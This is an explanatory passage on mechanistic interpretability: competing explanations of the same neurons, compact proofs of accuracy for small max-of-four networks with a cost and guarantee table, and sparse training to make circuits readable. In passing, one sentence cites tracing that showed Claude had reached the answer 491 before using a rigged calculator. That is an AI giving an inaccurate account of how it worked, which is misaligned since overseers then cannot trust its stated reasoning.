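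Researchers can also agree on which neurons matter and still describe them differently. Say a lender's network requests a manual review when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a problem. One neuron, u, counts the reports, and another, v, equals 1 if both agencies reported a problem and 0 otherwise. The network requests a review if u − 2v is positive. We could say that it checks whether at least one agency reported a problem but not both, or that it counts the reports and checks whether the number is odd.

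Both descriptions match every decision, and both can pass causal tests. The "at least one but not both" description correctly predicts what happens when researchers copy the value of u or v from one application to another. The "odd number" description also predicts the result correctly when they copy both values together. Either description is enough to predict the decisions, but matching the output and passing one kind of causal test does not always show which steps the network takes.

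### What a short explanation can guarantee

An explanation can describe the right mechanism and still be too incomplete to guarantee how the network will behave. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 151 small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give the most attention to the largest number and then copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For example, if the numbers are 31, 30, 12 and 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 31.

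Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks. The longest proof consists of running a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. They made shorter proofs by using the explanation to skip most cases, but then had to assume that any part of the network it doesn't cover lowers accuracy as much as possible.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
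|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule for how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are right 99.9% of the time, but the third proof can guarantee only 70.2%, because the explanation ignores small irregularities. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 in a random direction. Their total will typically be about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 1.0. As errors pass through more parts of the network, the worst case can grow until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why real errors don't build up like this.

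Guarantees can also indicate how faithful an explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that more closely matched the simplified account of attention. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior, although the results would no longer be strict proofs.

How much this matters depends on the question. A company that promises its network will never penalise a district makes a claim about every possible application, so small irregularities could prove it wrong. But a doctor who asks why one patient's score was low needs a true statement about a single calculation. Partial explanations have already answered questions like the doctor's. For instance, tracing helped show that Claude had worked out the answer 491 before it used the rigged calculator.

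### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could also make networks easier to explain by training them with fewer connections. Barez and colleagues describe a method from Gao and colleagues that keeps only the largest weights after each training step and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training continues, until in some networks fewer than 1% are left. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. Gao and colleagues confirmed that these circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the tasks by replacing activations with their averages.

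Removing weights generally makes a network worse at its tasks, but making the network larger can compensate. Among sparse networks that performed equally well, the larger ones had smaller and more readable circuits. However, training sparse networks takes substantially more computing power than usual, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A network with 10 million nonzero weights performs about 20 million operations per token. Someone could read these in less than eight months instead of 500 years, and a circuit for one task would include only a small part of them.

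Training a sparse network does not explain a dense one that is already in use, because the two may reach the same decision for different reasons. A lender would have to use the sparse network to make its decisions, and accept any loss of accuracy. Draye and colleagues instead trained an existing language model further so that its attention copies from only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, and its traced graphs became easier to analyse. However, tracing still required a substitute for the blocks of neurons, and the explanations apply only to the modified model, so a lender would have to use that model to make its decisions too.
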